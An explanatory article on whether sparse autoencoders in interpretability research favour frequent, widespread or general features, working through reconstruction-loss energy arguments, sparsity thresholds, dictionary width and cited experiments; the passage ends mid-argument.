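# Do sparse autoencoders favour global features over local ones, and what does reconstruction loss have to do with it?

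## What a sparse autoencoder does, and three meanings of "global"

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, and researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour by its internal parts. In an early example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied SAEs to a one-layer language model and found thousands of directions, including ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences.

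Training rewards an SAE mainly for copying the original activation closely. A common criticism is that this makes SAEs favour "global" features, which are widespread and often active, over "local" ones. Such a bias would matter most to people who do not know in advance what they are looking for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review two large evaluations in which SAEs did worse than simple baselines at detecting and steering concepts the user had named beforehand. They argue that SAEs are strongest at discovering unknown concepts. Someone using an SAE this way has no list to check its output against, so they could easily miss a systematic gap.

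### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token. In the layer that Bricken and colleagues studied, the vector had 512 entries, one per neuron.

Vision transformers work in much the same way, with image patches in place of tokens. The model cuts the image into a grid of square patches, flattens each patch into a vector, applies a learned linear map and adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks the patch's place. Attention layers then mix information between the patches, as *Contextual Vision Transformers for Robust Representation Learning* (2023) describes. A 14-by-14 grid gives 196 patch vectors at each layer, plus one for a class token, which has no patch and gathers information about the whole image.

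Some researchers study one vector per text or per image instead. Using one vector per token or patch has the advantage of showing where something is. *CFM* (2026), which builds a concept model on top of the image model CLIP, encodes every patch separately to get concepts with a location, and *ConceptScope* (2025) displays patch-level activations as coarse masks over the picture. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) averages a language model's vectors over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens before encoding them. One vector per token is therefore a convention, though nearly all SAEs in common use follow it.

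Attention adds information about the context to each token's vector. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in a token's vector. A property of the whole document, such as being a contract, can therefore be present in every token's vector, even a comma's.

Reading such a vector one neuron at a time is the simplest approach, but it mostly fails because single neurons respond to unrelated things. One neuron in Bricken and colleagues' model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that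 are nearly perpendicular. The overlap between them does little harm as long as few features are present at once. The hypothesis has a good deal of indirect support but is unconfirmed, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, still introduces it with an "if".

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let $\mathbf{x}$ be an activation vector with $n$ entries. The SAE has $m$ latents, usually with $m$ much larger than $n$. Its encoder computes one number per latent, and its decoder adds up the latents' directions in those proportions:

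$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the code, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, the $\mathbf{b}$ terms are constant offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries of the code to zero. The set of decoder directions is the dictionary, and $m$ is its width. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on their 512-dimensional activations. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports dictionaries with up to 16 million latents, trained on activations from GPT-4.

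Many papers call the SAE's units "features", which blurs a distinction that matters for any question about bias. A latent is a unit of the SAE, while a feature is a property that the studied network represents, whether or not the dictionary contains a latent for it.

Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the following loss over $N$ activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(\lVert \mathbf{x}_j-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{z}_j)\Big)$$

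The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second term penalises too much activity in the code, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without a limit on activity, a wide SAE could copy its input by using all its latents at once, even if no single latent meant anything. The limit pushes each latent to specialise in one recurring pattern. L0, the average number of latents active per token or patch, measures how tight the limit is.

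Three variants account for most of the dictionaries in use, and they differ in how they impose the limit.

- **ReLU with an L1 penalty.** The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and $S(\mathbf{z})$ is the sum of the latents' activations. Bricken and colleagues fix every decoder direction at length 1. Otherwise training could halve all the activations, double the directions and so cut the penalty without changing the copy at all. The penalty also shrinks the activations that survive, and L0 follows from $\lambda$ only indirectly, so that reaching a chosen L0 takes trial and error.
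- **TopK.** The encoder keeps the $k$ largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero. No penalty is necessary, and in Gao and colleagues' version the main loss is the squared error alone. L0 equals $k$ by construction, but a token that carries little information gets exactly as many latents as a rich one.
- **BatchTopK.** Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the limit to a whole batch: from $B$ vectors the SAE keeps the $B \times k$ largest values, wherever they fall. With their batch of 4,096 vectors and $k=32$, that means 131,072 values. Some tokens then used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so that a token's code no longer depends on which other tokens happen to be in the batch.

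In practice, TopK and BatchTopK training adds a small auxiliary term to the loss to revive dead latents, which have stopped activating on any input. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they took no precautions, compared with 7% in their largest SAE when they did.

The choice of $\sigma$ also brings assumptions about the data. In *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out that a ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it suits concepts that such a boundary can separate from the rest. TopK latents compete with one another, which suits concepts that each occupy their own range of angles, but a fixed $k$ works badly when some concepts need more latents than others. A dictionary can therefore miss a feature for reasons unrelated to the reconstruction loss.

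### Every token is a separate example

The loss sums errors over individual vectors, each with the same weight $1/N$, and has no term for a document or an image. The usual data preparation also removes the grouping of vectors by source. Bricken and colleagues ran their model on 40 million stretches of text, took 250 tokens from each and shuffled them so that each batch would mix vectors from diverse sources. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) drew four random patches from each image.

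Lubana and colleagues express the same fact in terms of probability. Minimising a sum of this kind amounts to finding the most probable codes under a prior, and because the sparsity term is also a sum over tokens, the prior is a product of identical factors:

$$P(\mathbf{z}_1,\dots,\mathbf{z}_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(\mathbf{z}_t)$$

Under such a prior, the latents active on one token give no information about those active on the next, and the expected number of active latents stays the same throughout a text. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) makes the corresponding point about neighbouring image patches. Neither assumption fits real text or pictures. The loss scores each token independently, but the vectors it scores still carry context. It doesn't prevent a latent from being active on every token of a contract, but it gives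 no extra reward for staying active from one token to the next.

Even when the loss weights every vector equally, a long vector can have more influence than a short one because it can produce a larger squared error. Gao and colleagues remove this difference by scaling every input to length 1. Without this scaling, the difference could matter a good deal in vision transformers, where a few patches have unusually long vectors.

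### Frequency, extent and generality

People who call a feature global may have any of three properties in mind.

A feature's frequency is the share of tokens or patches in the data on which it is active. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) writes it as $p_i = \Pr[\mathbf{f}_i \neq \mathbf{0}]$, the probability that feature $i$ is present in a randomly chosen activation. Bricken and colleagues call the same quantity "feature density" when they measure it on a latent.

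Extent is how much of a single text or image the feature covers when it is present. If all texts have the same length, the two quantities obey a simple identity:

$$\text{frequency} = \text{share of texts containing the feature} \times \text{average extent}$$

Suppose one text in a thousand is a legal contract, and a latent for contracts is active on every token of those texts. Its extent is 100% and its frequency is 0.1%. Suppose also that "the" occurs in every text and makes up one token in twenty. A latent for "the" has an extent of only 5%, in scattered single tokens, but its frequency is also 5%, fifty times that of the contract latent.

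Generality is the breadth of the concept. "Animal" is more general than "dog", because every dog is an animal. Within such a pair, the general concept is always at least as frequent as the specific one. Among unrelated concepts, a broader one can be less frequent. For example, "the" is a single word, but it appears far more often than animals do. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of latents for "the" in particular contexts, such as physics, each less general than the word itself.

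A position feature records where a token or patch is, regardless of its content. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) looked for such features among dense latents, which they define as latents active on more than 10% of tokens. They measured the rank correlation between the strength of each latent's direction in the activations and the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the input. They classed a latent as positional if the correlation was above 0.4 or below −0.4. They suggest that the network keeps this information in every vector because it is always relevant. To predict a full stop, for example, a model has to track how far into the sentence it is.

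| Latent for | Frequency | Extent when present | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word "the" | high | one token at a time | narrow: a single word |
| "this text is a legal contract" | low | the whole document | fairly broad: leases, sales, employment |
| position in the sentence | high, whatever the content | a stretch of each sentence | does not apply: no subject matter |
| Arabic script | low | most of a passage | broad: several languages |

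The last row is a real case. Arabic script made up 0.13% of Bricken and colleagues' training tokens, but the latent for it was active on every token of one short passage they display. The latent also responded to Farsi and Urdu.

Even position is less uniform than the table suggests. According to the LessWrong post *understanding positional features in layer 0 saes*, the SAEs it examines have fewer positional latents than there are positions, and each latent covers only a local range. Every token has a position, but a given latent may be active on only a small share of tokens. So a feature and the latents that represent it can differ widely in frequency.

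Two related uses of "global" and "local" cause confusion. Ro and colleagues call a latent global when it draws on evidence from the whole image, and they call the breadth of that evidence its information scope. A latent labelled "dog" may depend on the entire animal or just on a texture like fur. Scope is separate from extent, since a single background patch can hold information about the whole image. Bricken and colleagues use "local code" to mean that one latent represents a combination, such as the word "the" in physics text. A compositional code would use one latent for the word and another for the subject.

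### The claim in each meaning

An SAE favours global features if, at a given width and L0, they are more likely than local features to get a latent that tracks them accurately. Testing this means comparing the dictionary with what the network represents. A dictionary full of frequent latents is little evidence of a preference if most of the network's features are frequent too.

If "global" means frequent, a preference for global features would mean that SAEs mostly miss the rare ones. Bricken and colleagues expected this because a rare feature offers fewer examples to learn from. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* describes another way this could happen, even in a wide dictionary. When a feature takes values along a curve, such as a circle, an SAE can keep lowering its loss slightly by covering the curve with more and more latents, which leaves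 fewer for rarer features.

If "global" refers to extent, the claim is that the more widespread of two equally frequent features fares better. The loss doesn't obviously support this. A feature active on all 500 tokens of one document and a feature active on one token in each of 500 documents contribute to the same number of terms in the sum. If they are also equally strong and overlap equally with other features, leaving out either one raises the loss by the same amount, because the increase depends on frequency and squared size. Lubana and colleagues and Mencattini and colleagues expect the opposite bias, in which scoring tokens or patches independently breaks widespread structure into pieces.

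If "global" means general, the claim is that a sparse autoencoder learns a latent for "animal" but not for "dog". A small dictionary might well do this, since the general concept occurs at least as often as the specific one. The sparsity limit favours the opposite, because a single "dog" latent uses fewer active latents than an "animal" latent plus another for what distinguishes dogs from other animals.

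The same dictionary could therefore miss rare features, split widespread ones and represent specific concepts more readily than general ones. A test for one of these effects doesn't show whether the other two occur.

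## Which features the reconstruction loss pays for

If the network has more features than the SAE has latents, some features will have no latent. Training lowers the reconstruction loss, so the features most likely to get a latent are those whose absence would raise the loss most. In an idealised case, a simple formula gives the size of that increase.

### The cost of leaving a feature out

Write an activation vector as a sum of features, $\mathbf{x} = \sum_i a_i \mathbf{f}_i$. Here $\mathbf{f}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, and $a_i$ is the feature's size on that token, which is zero when the feature is absent. Assume that all the directions are perpendicular. Assume also that the encoder is ideal, meaning that it outputs exactly $a_i$ for every feature that has a latent. The error then consists only of the set $U$ of features without one:

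$$\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{i \in U} a_i \mathbf{f}_i$$

By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of this error is the sum of the squared sizes. Averaging over the data gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 = \sum_{i \in U} \mathbb{E}[a_i^2] = \sum_{i \in U} p_i\, s_i^2$$

where $p_i$ is the feature's frequency and $s_i^2$ is its mean squared size on the tokens where it is present. The product $p_i s_i^2$ is the feature's energy. Each missing feature adds its own energy to the loss, whatever else is missing, so an SAE with $m$ latents does best by keeping the $m$ features with the most energy.

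A feature of size 1 that appears on 20% of tokens has an energy of 0.20 × 1² = 0.20. A feature of size 5 that appears on 0.1% of tokens has an energy of 0.001 × 5² = 0.025, an eighth as much. Because the second feature is 200 times rarer, it would need a size of √200 ≈ 14.1 to match the first. But the common feature would have less energy than the rare one if its size were only 0.3, since 0.20 × 0.3² = 0.018.

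So the loss favours high-energy features, and frequency is only one factor in a feature's energy. The formula does not include extent, and generality matters only through its effect on frequency.

The formula overstates the loss from omitting very frequent features, because the decoder's constant offset $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ can supply a missing feature's average value, leaving only the variation around that average as error. For a feature whose size is always the same when present, the added loss falls from $p_i s_i^2$ to $p_i(1-p_i)s_i^2$. This lowers it from 0.20 to 0.16 for the common feature above and barely changes it for the rare one. Omitting a feature with the same size on every token would add no loss, so the most widespread feature possible would not need a latent.

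### Overlap, co-occurrence and imperfect encoders

The assumptions hold only roughly in real networks. Under superposition, the feature directions cannot all be perpendicular. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a set of artificial activations with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. On average, each feature's direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. They estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google.

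Because of this overlap, other latents can stand in for part of a missing feature, so leaving it out adds less to the reconstruction loss. A single neighbour with an overlap of 0.15 recovers at most 0.15², or about 2%, of the missing energy, but several together could recover more. Overlap also causes errors even on features that have a latent, because the encoder is one linear map followed by a simple cut-off and picks up interference from neighbouring features.

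The formula applies only when each latent points along exactly one feature, and co-occurrence can break this assumption even when the features' directions are perpendicular. Suppose two features of size 1 each appear on 10% of tokens, and appear together on 5%, with a single latent available for both. If the latent points along one of them, it lowers the loss by 0.10. If it points halfway between them, it captures both completely where they appear together, which lowers the loss by 0.05 × 2 = 0.10. It also captures half the energy on the 10% of tokens where only one appears, which lowers the loss by another 0.05. The mixture therefore lowers the loss more, by 0.15 in total, but it leaves no clear answer to which of the two features the SAE has kept. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) analyses this effect in general and finds that the advantage of combining concepts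 in one latent depends on how often they appear together.

An L1 penalty or a tilted loss also changes the ranking. An L1 penalty sets a minimum size below which activating a latent doesn't reduce the total loss. A tilted loss gives large errors extra weight, so it would count rare failures more heavily than a plain average does.

### The order of learning

The energy argument describes the best possible dictionary, but training may stop before reaching it. Frequent features have a second advantage here. The gradient of the squared error with respect to a latent's decoder direction is

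$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \mathbf{d}_i}\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 = -2\,z_i\,(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

When $z_i$ is zero, the gradient is also zero. The latent's encoder weights don't change either, because the activation function is flat there. A latent therefore learns only from the tokens on which it is active, unless an auxiliary loss term for dead latents also updates it.

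In a batch of 4,096 tokens, a latent for a feature active on 20% of tokens learns from about 820 of them. A latent for a feature active on 0.1% learns from about four, and one for a feature active on one token in a million gets a useful example roughly every 244 batches. At the start of training, the latent's activation and the remaining error both also grow with the feature's size, so the average pull towards the feature's direction is proportional to its frequency times its squared size, which is its energy. Adam, a commonly used optimiser, narrows the gap between features by rescaling each weight's updates according to their recent size.

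More training data should shrink this disadvantage but not the one from limited width, since a longer run doesn't create more latents. In principle, training on more data could therefore distinguish the two.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) offers some evidence by comparing nine SAEs trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The SAEs saw the same data in the same order but had different random starting points. The latents that fired most often in one SAE had counterparts in all the others, while those that fired least often tended to have none. Longer training increased the agreement between SAEs, which would be expected if rare features were still being learned. But rare latents could also differ because there are more rare features than latents available to represent them, and each SAE learns a different selection. However,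 a considerable number of unmatched latents fired more often than the shared ones.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched latents to labelled attributes of birds in photographs. Very few birds in the dataset have purple underparts, and none of the four images retrieved through the latent matched to that attribute showed it. The paper attributes this to too little training signal, which is plausible, but one failure can't show whether more pictures of birds with purple underparts would have fixed it.

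### Tests with known features

With artificial data, researchers can check exactly which features an SAE finds. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave each SAE an L0 of 20 and 3,200 latents, enough for one per feature. Besides TopK and BatchTopK, they tested JumpReLU, which learns an activation threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing width within a single dictionary.

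In one version, every feature was active on 0.625% of samples. In the other, frequencies ranged from about 0.0003% to 6.3%, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Features had the same distribution of sizes in both versions, so their energies differed only because of frequency.

| SAE type | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
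| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

When features had unequal frequencies, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance but recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the reconstruction objective biases SAEs towards frequent features. The TopK result is the strongest support for this, because the TopK SAE found nearly all the features when frequencies were equal and less than half when they were not. The results for the other three types are weaker evidence, because those SAEs also failed when frequencies were equal, and frequency can't explain that failure.

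Recovering the rare features would lower the loss very little, because under this experiment's frequency distribution the most frequent 43% of features hold nearly 99% of the total energy, and the rarer half hold less than 1%. If TopK recovered that 43%, an ideal encoder would have explained almost all the variance with them. TopK explained only 71%, which suggests that most of the remaining error came from encoding the recovered features badly, not from missing the rare ones. An SAE in that position can lower its loss more by improving common latents than by finding another rare feature.

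SAEs recover rare features better in a less extreme setting. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports F1 scores of about 0.95 for the rarest quarter of features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, using as many latents as features. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a feature's occurrences that a latent catches with the share of the latent's activations that are correct. However, the benchmark's lowest base frequency is 0.05%, about 160 times the lowest in Korznikov and colleagues' data. Rare features are evidently learnable when the dictionary is wide enough and they are not too rare, but the benchmark's recommended test uses only 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose that width because SAEs for language models are always narrower than the unknown number of real features.

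### Concept frequency in Claude 3 Sonnet

Nobody has a list of the features in a real network, but researchers can start from a list of concepts and look for them in the dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained three SAEs, each with an L1 penalty, on a layer halfway through the model.

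The test covered chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. Templeton and colleagues chose words with few other meanings and a wide range of frequencies. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt naming it and took the five latents most active on the last token. The model then wrote an explanation of each latent, and a human rater judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. They estimated each word's frequency by searching text similar to the SAE's training data for the word with a space on either side.

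Elements that the text mentioned often almost always had a latent, and those it mentioned rarely or never almost always lacked one. Wider dictionaries reached rarer concepts, and the frequency required was similar in all four categories. What mattered was the number of latents that were still alive at the end of training:

| Width | Dead latents | Latents alive | One divided by latents alive |
|---|---|---|---|
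| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent at a frequency slightly below the figure in the last column. Templeton and colleagues concluded that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. They added that if the SAE also needs a fixed number of examples of each feature to learn it, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. The widest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the narrowest but only about 11 times as many live ones, because many of the added latents were dead.

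The result fits the energy argument well. Suppose the frequency of the $n$th most common feature is proportional to $1/n$, as in Zipf's law for words, and features are about equally strong. A dictionary that keeps the $N$ most common features then has a cut-off frequency proportional to $1/N$, which is the pattern in the table. By that argument, the cut-off should be sharp, whereas the measured probability rose gradually with frequency, but differences in strength between concepts would make the cut-off gradual.

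Templeton and colleagues could not tell from this test whether a concept's frequency in the SAE's training data or in the model's own explained which concepts had latents, because the two datasets were so similar. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet only about 60% of them had a latent in the widest dictionary, so the missing latents don't simply reflect gaps in the model's knowledge. The model may still represent rarely mentioned concepts more weakly. Templeton and colleagues also warn that a missing latent doesn't mean the information is missing, since latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

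### A later theorem and its test

The closest later check compares dictionaries with one another instead of with a list of concepts. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, begin with a proof that a dictionary with too few latents still recovers the most frequent features. Let $T(m)$ be the sum of the frequencies of all features after the $m$ most frequent. For an SAE with $m$ latents, the theorem guarantees a close match for any feature with

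$$p_i \geq C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the width. The intuition is close to the energy argument. A dictionary could simply keep the top $m$ features, at a cost of roughly $T(m)$. If training comes within a constant factor of the best possible loss, it can't have left out a feature that would cost much more than that.

The guarantee relies on strong assumptions. Every input must have the same number of active features, equal to the L0 limit. For any two features, each must sometimes appear without the other. Each feature's size must be spread over the same range. This rules out a rare feature that is much stronger than the rest, so energy is nearly the same as frequency. Even then, if frequency falls as the inverse square of rank, the guarantee covers only a number of features proportional to $\sqrt{m}$, although the SAEs recovered far more in simulations.

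To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072, on two models that turn a whole text into one vector, so a feature's frequency is the share of texts it appears in, not the share of tokens. About 72.6% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries for one model, and 69.4% for the other, had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every wider dictionary. More frequent features were more likely to have such counterparts. Dictionaries of equal width trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, and features that were frequent in both were again more likely to match.

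These results support the claim that sparse autoencoders allocate latents to frequent features first. They don't reproduce the 2024 threshold, because they don't include an independent count of how often each concept occurs. A latent's firing rate is a poor substitute for that count, since a latent can combine several features or cover only part of one.

### When one feature takes many latents

So far each feature has needed exactly one latent. A day of the week or a colour is harder to fit into that scheme, because its values can lie along a curve in activation space. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* allows for such features by letting feature $i$ take any number of latents, $n_i$. The model assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The expected loss then splits into a sum, which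 the SAE minimises within its total width $N$:

$$\min_{n_1, n_2, \dots} \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

$L_i(n)$ is the average loss on feature $i$ when it is present and has $n$ latents. If a feature is either present at size 1 or absent, one latent reconstructs it perfectly and a second adds nothing. If all features are like this, the loss is lowest when each of the $N$ most frequent features has one latent. A feature that lies on a curve can benefit from many more. In experiments with points on a circle and an L1 penalty, SAEs divided the circle into shorter and shorter arcs, one per latent, and the loss kept falling as dozens of latents were added.

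If each additional latent helps less than the one before, the best allocation can be found by giving every new latent to the feature where it lowers the total most. Take a common feature with $p = 0.2$ and a loss of $1/n$ once it has $n$ latents. Going from $n$ to $n+1$ lowers the total by

$$0.2\left(\frac{1}{n}-\frac{1}{n+1}\right) = \frac{0.2}{n(n+1)}$$

A rare feature with $p = 0.001$ needs one latent, which reduces its loss from 1 to 0 and so lowers the total by 0.001. The common feature's 14th latent lowers the total by more than that (0.2/182, or 0.0011), and its 15th by less (0.2/210, or 0.00095). The common feature therefore gets 14 latents before the rare one gets any.

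A bias towards frequent features can produce narrow latents. If the 14 latents divide the common feature evenly, each is active on about 1.4% of tokens and represents only a small range of the feature's values. Someone browsing this dictionary would find many specific latents and might conclude that the SAE favours local features, even though these latents exist because the feature behind them is frequent. In a dictionary of 14 latents, the rare feature would be missing altogether.

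The size of this effect depends on how quickly extra latents on a feature stop reducing the loss. Suppose the loss on a feature with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$, and the frequency of the $i$th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. When $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the width $N$. When $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, so a shrinking share of the latents goes to new features. In a simulation with $\alpha = 0.5$, where the loss fell slowly for one very common feature and every other feature needed a single latent, 100 million latents covered only 3 million features.

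It is uncertain whether real SAEs behave like this. The main evidence against it comes from the same paper. When the artificial features also varied in strength, which is more realistic, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension of the feature's subspace, or four for a circle. The SAE then learned a set of axes instead of dividing the curve into pieces. The decoder directions of real SAEs are also mostly evidence against it. If many latents shared one curve, neighbouring directions should be nearly identical, but few were in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. More were in an SAE for the image model Inception-v1, though these may just be duplicates.

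Estimates of the exponents are inconclusive. The paper estimates $\alpha$ at 0.5 to 0.7 for Gemma Scope, based on how latent frequencies decline with rank. But the measured slopes were −0.57 and −0.74, and under the paper's formula, where the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, these would make $\alpha$ negative, which would suggest the harmless case. Both readings assume that latents correspond one-to-one with features, which is itself in doubt.

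### Global and local capture of a curved feature

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how real SAEs divide such features. They use "global" and "local" in yet another sense, for two ways of representing a single feature. In global capture, a small group of latents spans the subspace that contains the curve, and the same group is active at every point on the curve. In local capture, or tiling, each latent responds to one region of the curve, and together the latents cover all of it. Tiling becomes possible when a feature has more latents than its subspace has dimensions, and the allocation model predicts this kind of surplus for common features.

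Tiling takes two forms. In shattering, different regions use almost entirely different latents. In dilution, many partly redundant latents overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole curve. Bhalla and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on artificial mixtures of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. The SAEs captured shapes globally best with about four active latents per input. Shattering occurred with fewer active latents and dilution with more.

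They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For features such as years, colours and days of the week, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained most of what was left. Reconstruction kept improving well beyond the number of latents the feature's dimensions would require. This places the SAEs in the dilution regime and is less reassuring than the experiments in which reconstruction of artificial features stopped improving after a few latents. The study did not measure which features were missing, so it doesn't establish that the extra latents displaced rare features.

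Different latents responded most strongly to different days of the week. For years, some latents responded to the decade and others to the final digit. A latent for years ending in 7 may be one piece of a much more common feature, the year, even though it looks like a separate, narrow feature.

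## How sparsity and limited width reshape the features

The energy ranking reflects only reconstruction error, not sparsity. The sparsity limit changes which features get a latent and, together with limited width, what the latents represent.

### The size threshold under an L1 penalty

Take a feature that has size $a$ whenever it is present, and a latent whose decoder direction matches it exactly. If the latent's activation is $z$, each token with the feature adds this much to the loss:

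$$(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $z = a - \lambda/2$. The latent therefore stores the feature at slightly less than its true size, and if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$, the best activation is zero. With the best activation the loss on such a token is $\lambda a - \lambda^2/4$, compared with $a^2$ if the feature has no latent. The difference is $(a-\lambda/2)^2$, so a latent for a feature of frequency $p$ lowers the average loss by

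$$p\,\max\!\left(a-\tfrac{\lambda}{2},\,0\right)^2$$

When $\lambda$ is zero, the saving is the feature's energy. With a penalty, frequency still multiplies the saving, but a feature smaller than the threshold of $\lambda/2$ saves nothing, however common it is.

Here are three features with $\lambda = 1$, which puts the threshold at 0.5:

| Feature | Size | Frequency | Energy | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
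| Faint topic | 0.4 | 10% | 0.016 | 0 |
| Slightly stronger topic | 0.6 | 10% | 0.036 | 0.001 |
| Phrase | 4 | 0.05% | 0.008 | 0.006 |

The faint topic has twice the energy of the phrase, but the SAE drops it even if the dictionary has spare latents. The stronger topic passes the threshold, but its latent lowers the loss by only about 3% of the topic's energy, so in a narrow dictionary the phrase would get a latent first. An L1 penalty therefore favours rare, strong features over common, weak ones, the opposite of the frequency bias described in the last section.

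The threshold applies to the whole error on a token, not to each feature separately. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) analyses an idealised SAE that always finds the best code. A new latent can lower this SAE's loss only if the remaining error on some input is longer than the threshold. Two perpendicular features of size 0.4 that occur together leave an error of length 0.57. With a threshold of 0.5, a latent for the pair would lower the loss, but a latent for either feature alone would not.

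### Competition for slots in TopK

TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty and don't shrink activations, but they allow at most $k$ active latents per token. If the features are perpendicular and the encoder is ideal, as in the energy argument, the SAE minimises error by keeping the $k$ largest feature activations. A latent then reduces the error only on tokens where its feature is among those $k$.

With $k = 32$, a topic feature of size 0.4 is dropped on a token that carries 40 stronger features but kept on a comma that carries only 20. A latent for the topic could therefore be active on a text's punctuation and inactive on its most informative words.

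BatchTopK ranks activations across a whole batch, so in effect it applies one cut-off to all tokens. This makes it more like the L1 case, except that features above the cut-off keep their full size. With a cut-off of 0.5, the faint topic in the table would not reduce the reconstruction loss at all, while the phrase would reduce it by its full energy of 0.008. A lower $k$ raises the cut-off, and a badly chosen $k$ can also distort the latents that stay active.

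### Does the penalty work against widespread features?

Many of the properties people hope to find with SAEs belong to a phrase, a passage or a whole text. A latent for "this passage is in English" would have to be active on every token of the passage and would incur the L1 penalty each time. A feature confined to one token incurs it only once, so SAEs seem to favour localised features.

In a weaker version of the argument, the SAE learns the widespread feature, but the latent is active only at positions where the improvement in reconstruction outweighs the sparsity penalty. Someone looking at the latent would see that the texts that activate it share a topic, but could not explain why it activates on one word and not the next. The feature would look localised even though the property holds throughout the text.

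The argument counts the cost at every position but leaves out the gain, which also recurs at every position. Suppose a feature has size $a$ on all $T$ tokens of a passage. A latent for it reduces the squared error by $T(a^2-\lambda^2/4)$ and adds $T\lambda(a-\lambda/2)$ to the penalty. The net saving is

$$T\left(a-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

Both the gain and the cost grow in proportion to $T$, so extent alone can't turn a useful latent into a useless one.

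For the argument to work, widespread features must also be fainter at each position. Suppose a feature's squared sizes add up to 16 over a passage, however many tokens it covers. With $\lambda = 1$, the saving falls quickly as the feature spreads out:

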